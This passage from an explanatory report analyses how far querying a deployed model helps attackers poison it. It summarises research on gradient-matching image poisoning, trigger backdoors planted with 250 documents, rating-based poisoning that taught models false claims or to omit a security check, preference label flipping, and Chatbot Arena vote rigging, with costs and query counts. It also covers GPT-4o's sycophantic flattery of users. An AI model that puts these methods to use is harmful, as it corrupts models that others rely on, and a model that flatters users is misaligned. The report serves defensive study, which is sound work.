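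An attacker can't compute these gradients from a model's answers alone, because they depend on its weights. Geiping and colleagues computed them on a surrogate, a single network that had already finished training, and relied on the alignment to hold while the victim trained from different random weights. The alignment did hold on average. Ordinary training steps kept pushing a network trained on the poisoned pictures towards the error the attacker wanted, but eventually pushed a clean network away from it.

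| Victim | Share of training pictures altered | Largest change to a pixel (scale of 0 to 255) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 32 | 86% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16 | 90% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.05% | 8 | 80% |

ResNet-18 is a common 18-layer image network. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over ten randomly chosen targets, each tested on eight newly trained victim models. An earlier method reached 42.5 per cent in the setting where gradient matching reached 90. The ImageNet attack altered about 650 of 1.3 million pictures. Designing them took under four hours on one graphics processor, using a network that anyone could download.

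The attack worked much better when the attacker knew how the victim trained. Many developers randomly crop and flip their training pictures so that the network doesn't memorise exact pixels. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time against a victim that skipped this step and 32.5 per cent of the time against one that used it. When Geiping and colleagues applied the same random crops and flips while designing the poison, the success rate rose to 91 per cent. They didn't need queries to learn about this step, since it is standard practice.

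Geiping and colleagues also tested Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's data without showing the customer how the model works. They designed poison on a ResNet-18, altering 0.1 per cent of ImageNet by up to 32 units per pixel, and had the service train on the result five times. The wrong label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs and came first in one. The poison therefore had some effect on a model of unknown design, but the test covered only one target. They also uploaded the whole training set themselves, which an outsider attacking Penhallow could not do.

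### When poison works on a different model

A surrogate is useful only if poison designed on it also works on the target. Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with smaller pixel changes, using three image network architectures. Each figure is the success rate over 100 attacks.

| Surrogates used | Against ResNet-18 | Against MobileNet-V2 | Against VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
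| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two networks of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poison designed on ResNet-18 worked fairly well on MobileNet-V2 but hardly at all on VGG11. Designing it on more networks of the same type didn't help with VGG11, but using a mix of types raised the success rate from 8 to 35 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can therefore design poison against several types at once. Identifying the target's design through queries would save some computing, but the attack doesn't require it.

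Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied what makes a good surrogate. Their attacker wanted to lower a classifier's overall accuracy rather than cause one chosen error, and trained surrogates on separate data from the same source as the target's, without ever querying the target. The models were small and were trained to tell handwritten eights from nines or to recognise a face. In the digit experiments, the target had 500 clean training examples and the attacker added up to 125 poisoned ones, up to a fifth of the final training set.

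To design a poisoned example, Demontis and colleagues computed gradients, which measure how the classifier's error would change as they altered the example's features. Gradient matching instead uses gradients with respect to the model's weights. Poison designed on a surrogate worked best against the target when the two models' gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. This tended to happen when both models had a similar level of regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. In some cases, poison designed on a surrogate did more damage than poison designed on the target itself, probably because the surrogate's smoother error surface made effective examples easier to find. Random forests (collections of decision trees) resisted the attack, as did neural networks when the surrogate was a heavily regularised linear model.

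An outsider can't measure the alignment directly. Demontis and colleagues say an attacker may be able to estimate the target's regularisation with other published techniques, and advise choosing a surrogate that matches it. Fidelity is a poor substitute for alignment, because two models that give the same answers may respond differently to the same new training data.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) later applied gradient matching to language models, using it to make a model memorise a secret, such as an identity number, from someone else's training record. The attacker knows the record's layout but not the secret. In the version where the attacker can only contribute data, they use a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim to design examples that make the model treat similar but wrong numbers as unlikely. When the victim later trains on the true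 record, it memorises the number more strongly than it otherwise would. This version leaked up to 86 per cent of secrets from language models and up to 83 per cent from models that also take images. The attack reached 100 per cent only when the attacker could change the training procedure.

This attack requires queries because the attacker has to extract the secret from the deployed model, but the design stage requires only a surrogate model with the right architecture. If Penhallow built its assistant on a public model and announced which one, the insurer could download a close match without sending any queries.

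### Copying a recommender and then poisoning it

In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) copied a model by querying it, then used the copy to design poisoned data for the original model's next training run. They tested this on recommender systems that predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. They built nine such systems, using three designs and three datasets: film ratings, games on the Steam platform and beauty products on Amazon. The attacker knew the design but had none of the training data, and each query returned a ranked list of 100 items without scores.

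To make the copy, the attacker starts with a random item, asks for recommendations, adds one of the suggested items to the history and asks again. The resulting history resembles a real user's, which makes it informative and hard to spot. With 5,000 such histories, the copy and the original shared an average of 57 per cent of their top ten recommendations, compared with 45 per cent when the histories were random. The overlap was highest for films, at 75 per cent, and lowest for beauty products, at 29 per cent. Most copies still recommended well, on average finding the right next item about 95 per cent as often as the originals.

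The budget of 5,000 queries understates the traffic a provider would see. Yue and colleagues counted each history as one query, but the attacker needs a new list of recommendations after each item. Histories ran to 200 items for films and 50 for the other datasets. If the service answers one request at a time, 5,000 histories would take up to about a million requests for films and 250,000 for games or beauty products. At a tenth of a cent per request, that would cost up to about $1,000 for films and $250 for games or beauty products.

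Yue and colleagues then created fake users whose histories mixed the items they wanted to promote with items that the copy scored as unlikely to accompany them. The number of fake users was 1 per cent of the number of real ones, or 60 for films, 3,345 for games and 402 for beauty products. After retraining, they measured how high the promoted items ranked, on a scale from 0 to 1. For beauty products, the average score rose from 0.066 to 0.240. On one film recommender, the score for popular items rose only from 0.202 to 0.205, while the score for the least popular rose from 0.005 to 0.016. Across all the systems, unpopular items gained most in relative terms, though many still ranked low.

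Yue and colleagues also tried fake users whose histories alternated the promoted items with random ones, which requires no knowledge of the recommender. Histories designed on the copy worked better, so the queries used to build the copy did help the attacker. But designing the histories on the original recommender gave similar results to designing them on the copy. They concluded that their method of generating fake users, rather than the quality of the copy, may have limited the attack. If so, a query cap that leaves the attacker with a somewhat worse copy may do little to weaken the poisoning.

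The copy's fidelity mattered more in their other attack, which added items to one user's history and involved no retraining. Designing the attack on a copy of one recommender, rather than on the original, gave 95 per cent of the effect for films, but only 66 per cent for games and 56 per cent for beauty products.

The experiment has no comparison with a surrogate trained on public data, which would need no queries, so it can't show how much the queries add. Yue and colleagues also ran the recommenders themselves and put every fake user straight into the training set. Getting data into training is easier with recommenders than with chat assistants, because recommenders learn from the activity of ordinary accounts. The nearest equivalent at Penhallow is poisoning through ratings. The insurer's web pages are much less certain to reach the training data.

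### Finding an easy target

An attacker with several possible targets would like to know which is easiest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found that some attacks succeed far more often than others. They used gradient matching to try to make a model misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes, poisoning 1 per cent of the training set. Over eight trials per attack, the average success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks worked every time and 17 per cent worked in fewer than 40 per cent of trials.

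Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict the difference without running an attack. Their most successful method was to train 100 clean networks for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and check after every epoch whether each network classified the photograph correctly. This gave 4,000 predictions per photograph. Photographs that the networks nearly always classified correctly were harder to poison. For planes, attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the photographs most consistently classified correctly and 94 per cent of the time on the least consistent.

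This measure identifies the extremes well but is weaker in between. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, although it reached −0.51 for another attack. The measure failed on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. In one test, gradient matching succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts against the least consistent photographs, which should have been the easiest targets, and in 84 per cent against the middle group.

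Two other measures also account for the wrong label the attacker wants. One is the smallest single change to the weights, along the gradient, that produces the error. The other is a lower bound on the share of poison needed to reach those altered weights. Each measure correctly ordered the easiest and hardest wrong labels for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Predictor | What it takes to compute | What an outsider could do |
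|---|---|---|
| Consistency during training | Many clean training runs | Train surrogates on similar data |
| Smallest change to the weights | The model's weights | Compute it on a surrogate |
| Lower bound on the poison needed | The weights and the training data | Approximate both |
| Confidence of the finished model | One query, if the service returns scores | Query the target directly |

Queries directly supply only the last row, and in Xu and colleagues' test it didn't show which photographs were easier to poison. They compared two groups of plane photographs that the attacker wanted the model to call birds. The finished model classified both groups with over 99.8 per cent confidence on average. The attack succeeded on 47 per cent of attempts against photographs the model had classified consistently during training and 91 per cent against those it had classified less consistently, even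 though the less consistent group had slightly higher final confidence. The test was narrow because Xu and colleagues admitted only photographs with confidence above 98 per cent to that group, so the result doesn't show that a photograph at 55 per cent would be just as hard to poison.

An outsider who tried to track a model's consistency by querying each of Penhallow's releases would get three observations a year, while Xu and colleagues used 4,000. Surrogates would provide many more observations, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a photograph that is easy to poison on a surrogate is also easy to poison on the target. Their attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the training scheme, and they warn that attacks through surrogates perform much worse.

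The insurer wants to change how often the assistant makes a recommendation, which is a different problem from changing the label of one photograph. Here, queries do show how large a change is needed. The natural scale is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the recommendation rate, because a language model's scores translate into probabilities on that scale. Raising the rate from 50 to 60 per cent takes a change of 0.41, while raising it from 1 to 60 per cent takes 5.0, about twelve times as much. If each page moved the log-odds by a similar amount, the insurer would need far fewer pages to influence topics on which the assistant is already divided. That is a plausible reason for the insurer to map its 50 topics first, though the experiments on image classifiers don't test it.

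### What 250 documents can do without queries

In the 2008 attack on SpamBayes, the attacker needed to know little more than the victim's language. For some goals, attacking a language model takes no more knowledge than that. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. The intended behaviour was writing gibberish, so each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish.

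The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents amounted to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

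A smaller experiment, on a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, used a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned (trained further) a Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They also found it with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service using training data they supplied themselves.

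None of this required queries to guide the design. The attacker picks an arbitrary phrase for which the model has no established response, so there is no existing tendency to measure. The attacker also doesn't need to estimate the model's size, because the number of documents needed hardly depends on it. For this kind of backdoor, s(0) is already high for anyone who can get the documents into the training set, and a query limit does almost nothing to lower it.

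Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of backdoors and don't know whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive, and in their own language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so the documents didn't have to get past a web crawler or a filter.

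The insurer's task is harder than planting a trigger, because customers asking about skiing holidays won't type a secret phrase and the assistant has already been trained on thousands of pages about competing policies. An earlier experiment cited by Souly and colleagues is a little closer to what the insurer wants. In it, 100 poisoned examples in instruction training were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. But that attack targeted a later stage of training, where the dataset is much smaller and outsiders usually have less access.

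The share of poison does matter to an attacker who wants to damage a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data grew. The loss of quality approximately followed a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the share of poison, and C and a both changed with model size and training length. To poison 0.1 per cent of a training set of 260 billion tokens, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, compared with the 250 they needed for the trigger.

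The insurer's attempt to make the model favour one travel policy falls between these two cases. Like an attacker on general quality, the insurer wants to change ordinary answers, but only on a few topics. The number of pages it needs may depend on how much other text Penhallow collects about those topics, and neither experiment measures that. Queries could also help most in this case, because the insurer has to overcome an existing tendency and can measure that tendency by querying the model.

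### Seeded pages, search results and training

None of this can work unless the pages reach the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) looked beyond such well-known sources to public discussion interfaces, where people can add text to someone else's web page, and concluded that poisoning through them is feasible. They also developed an analysis called HALFLIFE to estimate whether malicious text would remain after web crawling and curation, and stress that anyone assessing such an attack needs to make this estimate.

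Suppose the insurer publishes its pages on Monday and the assistant recommends its policy on Thursday. Training can't be the cause if Penhallow hasn't retrained the model since Monday. Many assistants search the web before answering, so this one may have retrieved the new pages and repeated their content. In that case the insurer has influenced the search results without changing the model's weights.

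Queries are far more useful for influencing search than for planting training data. The insurer can edit a page, wait for the search engine to pick it up, ask the assistant again and repeat this many times before Penhallow next retrains the model. Penhallow can stop the effect by blocking the page from its search results. But if the text has changed the model's weights, removing the page does nothing until the next training run, and perhaps not even then.

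An auditor can separate the two effects by asking the same questions with search switched off. If the recommendation disappears, it came from search. If it remains, the auditor can ask an older version whose training data Penhallow collected before the pages went online. A difference between the versions suggests, but doesn't prove, that training on the pages caused the recommendation. Stronger evidence would come from finding the pages in the training data and comparing a smaller model trained with them to one trained without them.

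To count as query-guided poisoning of a deployed language model, a case would also need evidence that the attacker's questions shaped the pages. None of the experiments described here provides that evidence. Yue and colleagues carried out the full sequence, but on recommenders they had built themselves. Souly and colleagues state that they demonstrate no end-to-end attack, and nobody in their experiments designed poison from a deployed model's answers. A report that someone published pages and a chatbot later repeated them would not be enough either, unless it ruled out that the chatbot had found the pages through search and showed what the attacker had asked beforehand.

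### Checking whether it worked

The number of queries needed to check an attack depends on what the attacker planted. If a trigger works 90 per cent of the time and the behaviour never appears without it, three queries are enough, because the chance that the trigger fails all three times is one in a thousand. No practical query limit would prevent an attacker from running this check.

A change in ordinary recommendations is much harder to confirm. Suppose the assistant recommends the policy more often in answers about skiing after the release. Penhallow may have made the assistant more likely to name products in general, so the insurer needs a comparison topic, such as cruises, for which it published nothing. It then subtracts the change in the recommendation rate for cruises from the change for skiing. That calculation combines four measured rates, each with sampling error. To estimate the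 result to within 3 percentage points, the insurer needs about 4,270 queries for each rate, or about 17,000 in total, half before the release and half after. At 500 questions a day, a single account could finish each half in about 17 days. Even then, the comparison is valid only if the rates for the two topics would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

An attacker can't easily learn from a failed attempt. If the rate on skiing hasn't moved, Penhallow's crawler may have missed the pages, a filter may have removed them, or the model may have trained on them with no visible effect. Each would call for a different next step, but the assistant's answers look the same in all three cases.

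## Judging how far queries help someone manipulate ratings and rewards

Ratings give the insurer a more direct way to influence training than web pages do. Queries still give the insurer information about the model, but they also produce the answers that the insurer rates. In the experiments so far, producing answers to rate has mattered more than gaining information. A few hundred votes changed which statements a small model picked as true, and the attacker needed to know very little about the model to cast them.

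### From a click to an update

When a user clicks the better of two answers about ski insurance, Penhallow stores the question, both answers and the click as one comparison. A user who sees only one answer may give it a thumbs up or down.

The usual method of training a reward model on such comparisons assumes that users will prefer an answer scored r₁ to one scored r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. With scores of 3.4 and 2.1, that probability is 79 per cent. After each click, the training program adjusts the reward model to make that click more likely, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave the click a lower probability. In this example, a click on the first answer pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.21, while a click on the second pushes them together with a strength of 0.79, so a click that contradicts the model's prediction has almost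 four times the effect of one that agrees with it.

Training the assistant on these scores makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the assistant from moving too far from a reference model, usually the version from just before this stage. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty. Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where r is the reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If τ is 0.5 and the reward for naming the insurer's policy rises by 0.5, the log-odds of naming it rise by 1, which takes a rate of 10 per cent to 23 per cent.

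Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. It measures how far the probability of each answer has moved from that under a reference model, and adjusts the assistant so that the preferred answer gains more than the other. A related method, KTO, works similarly but uses single answers rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

An outsider enters this process at the start. The insurer chooses which questions and ratings to submit, and it can submit more of each by opening more accounts. It can't write the answers or see other people's ratings, and it doesn't know how much weight Penhallow gives any rating.

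### Rating text that the model wrote

Users can't write the model's answers and can only reward what it already says, but an attacker can prompt it to say something false and reward that. In the attack shown in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker asks questions designed to make the model give a true statement in some replies and a false one in others, then rates the false ones up and the true ones down. The provider later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's.

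The replies have to vary for this to work. If the model never produces the false statement, the attacker has nothing to reward, and if it always does, rewarding the statement changes the model very little. Trial queries can show whether a question produces a useful mixture of replies. Hillel and colleagues got the false statement in 43 per cent of replies from GPT-5, 47 per cent from Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and 68 per cent from Zephyr, another open model of that size. On GPT-5, they tested only the questioning, not the training.

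The main experiments used Zephyr, trained with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. One false claim concerned an invented animal. When the model had to choose between the claim and a denial, it chose the claim 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 per cent afterwards. The figure rose to 65 per cent when the attacker's questions also included the one that other users would later ask. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a provider that checked only such tests would have missed the attack.

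Collecting 200 votes takes little time or money. Even if only false replies were useful, an attacker would need about 465 queries to get 200 of them from GPT-5, which replies falsely 43 per cent of the time. Those queries would fit within a daily cap of 500 and cost under 50 cents.

Adding honest ratings gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, Zephyr chose the false headline 34 per cent of the time before the attack and 73 per cent after training on 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones. As with the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted, the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in one direction. Honest ratings on other subjects may push it in unrelated directions, so they don't cancel the effect.

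The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 malicious ratings, Zephyr went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000, half the training set, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. The attack worked better on computer code. After 200 malicious ratings, the model left out a security check in 60 per cent of its open-ended solutions, probably because it could already write code with or without the check and the ratings only had to make leaving it out more likely. The insurer's goal is closer to the code experiment, since the assistant already recommends the policy sometimes.

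Hillel and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with DPO and described the effects as comparable, but their figures of 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers are far lower. They also added every malicious rating directly to the training set. A commercial provider may discard some ratings or give them little weight, and the researchers could not test those safeguards.

This attack requires queries, because each vote rates an answer from the model. A limit on queries therefore also limits votes, though it can't limit how many web pages an attacker publishes. But because the attack takes only 200 votes, the query limit would have to be very tight to matter. A separate cap on how many ratings from one person enter training would restrict honest users less.

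### How many comparisons an attacker must alter

Most other work on poisoned preference data gives the attacker more access than a user has. In *Best-of-Venom*, an early example from 2024, attackers inserted whole comparisons into the dataset, writing both answers themselves, and the poisoned comparisons were hard to detect. Kusaka and colleagues consider a dishonest annotator who wants the model to write longer answers. The annotator can flip the label that marks the better answer but can't change the questions or answers. The researchers started with an existing attack that flips 5 per cent of the labels, then looked for a smaller set of flips that would train the same reward model.

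Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, searched for the fewest flips that would make DPO produce one particular model. Their method relies on the fact that a flip changes the push in a training step by a total of 1, whatever the scores are. In the ski insurance example, flipping the user's click replaces a push of 0.21 in one direction with a push of 0.79 in the other. In a simple enough model, each flip therefore has a fixed effect that the attacker can calculate before training starts, and the attacker then needs to find a set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change.

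| Experiment | Labels flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kusaka and colleagues, 73,907 comparisons | about 3,700 (5%) | Answers 25 to 44% longer |
| Kusaka and colleagues, 160,800 comparisons | about 8,000 (5%) | Answers 55 to 163% longer |
| Yang and colleagues, 50 comparisons | 7 (14%) | Model very close to the attacker's target |
| Yang and colleagues, 401 comparisons | 10 (2.5%) | Model very close to the attacker's target |

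The optimisation by Kusaka and colleagues reduced the number of flips needed by 8 to 13 per cent on the smaller dataset and 20 to 30 per cent on the larger one. It also weakened the attack on the larger dataset, where the increase in length for one model fell from 55 to 27 per cent. The low counts in the last two rows need more caution, because Yang and colleagues chose the flips first, worked out what target they would produce, and then tested whether their search could recover those flips. The experiment shows that the search works, but not that ten flips would achieve anything an attacker wants. Their model was also far simpler than a chat assistant. It was log-linear, meaning that it scores each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features.

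Yang and colleagues also proved a minimum number of flips an attacker needs. Let G be how strongly the honest comparisons would pull a model away from the attacker's target. In DPO with a scaling factor β, one flip can cancel at most 2β of that pull, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. If β is 0.1 and G is 10, the attacker needs at least 50 flips.

This bound helps to explain an apparent conflict over whether large datasets protect a model. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated bounds on how many new comparisons an attacker must add to impose a chosen behaviour, and these depend on the size of the existing dataset. Hillel and colleagues found that the amount of honest data hardly mattered. Both can be true, because the effect of honest data depends on what it is about. If Penhallow doubles the number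 of honest comparisons about travel insurance, G and the minimum number of flips roughly double, but adding a million comparisons about cooking may hardly change G. Nika and colleagues modelled an attacker who wants to control the model's behaviour in every situation, so nearly all the honest data counts against the attack. In *LLM Hypnosis*, almost none of the honest ratings concerned the invented animal.

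A trained preference may also affect what a model writes less than it affects the probabilities the model assigns to given answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers made 10 per cent of the pairs in a DPO training set favour answers hostile to AI whenever that subject came up. They compared the probability the model assigned to each answer in the poisoned pairs with how often it wrote hostile answers to new questions. The preference carried over only partly to the written answers, which fits the gap that Hillel and colleagues found between multiple-choice and open answers.

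None of the attackers in these experiments used queries to choose which labels to flip. They knew the dataset, and Yang and colleagues' attacker also knew the features that the model used. A member of the public can't flip somebody else's vote, and no number of questions to the assistant will reveal which comparisons Penhallow holds. The closest substitute for knowing the dataset is a public preference dataset, if Penhallow uses one. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a way to limit the damage by removing or down-weighting the comparisons whose flips would matter most, which a defender can do without knowing which labels an attacker flipped.

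### What an attacker gains by watching the learner

An attacker who can see how a model is changing can adjust each new rating accordingly. The clearest theory of how much this helps is about a simpler kind of learner. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation, or state. The program usually takes the action with the highest value, occasionally tries one at random, and updates the table after each reward. The attacker can raise or lower every reward by up to a fixed amount, and wants the program to learn particular actions in a few target states.

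Zhang and colleagues compared two attackers who both know the environment and the learning method. The non-adaptive attacker decides in advance how to change the reward for each state and action. The adaptive attacker sees the learner's whole table of value estimates at every step and chooses each change accordingly. The adaptive attack needs time at most polynomial in the number of states, while the bound for the non-adaptive attack is exponential. If one took n² steps and the other 2ⁿ, they would take 100 and 1,024 steps for 10 states, and 2,500 and about 10¹⁵ steps for 50 states.

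The difference arises because the non-adaptive attacker can't teach the program anything at a target state until the program gets there by chance. Suppose the states form a row, the program has learned to walk right, and the target is at the left end. If the program moves at random a tenth of the time, it steps left with probability 0.05. The chance of four left steps in a row is 1 in 160,000, and each additional state makes it 20 times smaller. The adaptive attacker temporarily rewards left steps to lead the program to the target, teaches it the new action there, and moves on to the next target without undoing the first.

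The polynomial result assumes that the attacker can make large enough changes to the rewards and that the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states. The exponential figure is an upper bound for one non-adaptive attack. There are examples in which random exploration takes that long, but a better-designed attack might be faster in other settings. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the permitted change to the rewards is below a threshold, the program eventually learns the right behaviour whatever the attacker observes. The threshold depends on how much better the best action is than the second best.

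Public queries supply much less information than that table. The insurer sees the assistant's answers but not the values behind them, and the assistant changes three times a year rather than after every rating. The insurer also controls only its own ratings, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker could alter every reward.

Log-probabilities would reveal a little more. Kusaka and colleagues give a formula in which training changes the log-odds between two answers by the difference in their rewards divided by τ. If the assistant was equally likely to recommend policies A and B before training, and picks A 73 per cent of the time afterwards, the rewards differed by about τ. This works only if training reached the best trade-off and the insurer can also query the reference model, which Penhallow may never have released. Even then, the insurer learns what the last round of training rewarded only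 after that round has finished.

If a provider retrained every day on new ratings, attackers would be closer to the adaptive case. Zhang and colleagues mention the chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations. After its release in 2016, a group of Twitter users quickly taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks.

Some attacks work without any view of the learner. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made programs learn to perform badly by changing the rewards in a small fraction of training steps, without knowing the learning method or how the environment worked. Knowing the model's current state should help the insurer more than it would help their attacker, because the insurer wants one specific recommendation rather than just poor performance.

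### Aiming votes at an anonymous model

Queries give an attacker essential information when voters aren't supposed to know which model they are judging. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, a user enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers at Google and four universities tested whether an attacker could recognise a model from its answer and then vote for or against it every time it appeared.

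The researchers could identify a model's family more than 90 per cent of the time by asking the model who it was, but the site already discarded votes on conversations that mentioned a model's name. They therefore asked 22 models many questions, collected 50 answers to each question from each model, and trained a small classifier for each question and target model. A classifier that used only the length of the answer was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using counts of each word in the answer raised accuracy to between 92 and 96 per cent on ordinary English questions, and the best questions gave over 95 per cent for most models. Building all the classifiers cost about 440 dollars.

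To estimate the votes needed, the researchers added simulated attackers to about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker votes only after recognising the target, so most queries lead to no vote. The last column shows how many accounts the attacker would need to finish in one day under a limit like Penhallow's of 500 questions per account.

| Change in rank | Votes | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
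| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 90 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 36 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 412 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 48 |

To move the target from second to first, the attacker sends about 65 queries for each vote, so a site that monitors only votes would miss most of the attacker's activity. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a way to waste fewer queries. Every vote slightly changes the ratings of all the models, so the attacker can also help the target by voting on pairs that don't include it. A few hundred votes in total can then improve the target's rank. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that a small number of votes can also change rankings on sites that compare models for vision, web design and search.

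The researchers who built the classifiers worked with Chatbot Arena on countermeasures, and estimated the attacker's cost as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + cost of the classifiers,

where N is the number of actions, m is the number allowed per account, and ⌈N/m⌉ is N/m rounded up. Requiring a login linked to a phone number or an existing online identity raises the first term, and so does a lower limit per account. Puzzles that are hard for bots raise the second, as does refusing to count votes on questions that someone has used before. Refusing repeated questions would force the attacker to train a new classifier each time, at about $2.20 per question. For the move from second to first, that adds about $99,000 if the site treats every question as used, but only about $1,500 if it counts just the questions that led to a vote.

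A site can also look for unusual voting. The researchers' statistical test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent. It failed against attackers who followed the public ranking in those votes, because their votes looked like everyone else's. Publishing a slightly wrong ranking exposed these attackers too, because they copied its errors, but it also gave honest visitors a less accurate list. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and its operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

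These votes change a ranking, not the models' weights. But providers also run their own comparisons before a release. If Penhallow showed users answers from two candidate versions of the assistant, the insurer could vote for whichever version recommended its policy. It wouldn't need a classifier to do this, because the recommendation appears in the answer.

### When ordinary ratings changed GPT-4o

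In April 2025, user ratings helped to change a model available to hundreds of millions of people, with no attacker involved. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

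Changing the weights of the reward signals can change which answer scores higher, even if nobody rates either answer differently. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.9 on thumbs ratings and 0.5 on the main signal, while a franker one scores 0.4 and 0.7. If thumbs ratings make up 10 per cent of the total, the franker answer scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.54. At 40 per cent, the agreeable answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.58. An outsider who doesn't know the weights can't predict what a given number of votes will achieve, and a provider that changes them may unknowingly make an existing campaign of votes more effective.

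The episode is good evidence that ratings can feed into a deployed model's rewards and affect its behaviour, and also evidence that a provider can miss the effect. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

This case shows little about how easily an attacker could do the same. The ratings came from a great many people who shared a mild liking for agreeable answers, and OpenAI doesn't report how many ratings it used. An attacker with a few hundred accounts would have to compete with all those people's ratings, at least on subjects they also rate. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, so it's unclear how much of the shift came from ratings alone. And the model became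 more agreeable in general, whereas the insurer wants it to favour one product.

Some developers now keep such ratings out of the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs up were unsuitable as rewards. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rated only the final answer, which taught the predictor to prefer long replies. They also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night. The developers kept the predictions only as additional scores for ranking answers the model had already written. Malicious votes could still affect which answers the developers used for further training, but the model would no longer be trained directly to earn a thumbs up.

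## Judging how far queries help a rival copy the model

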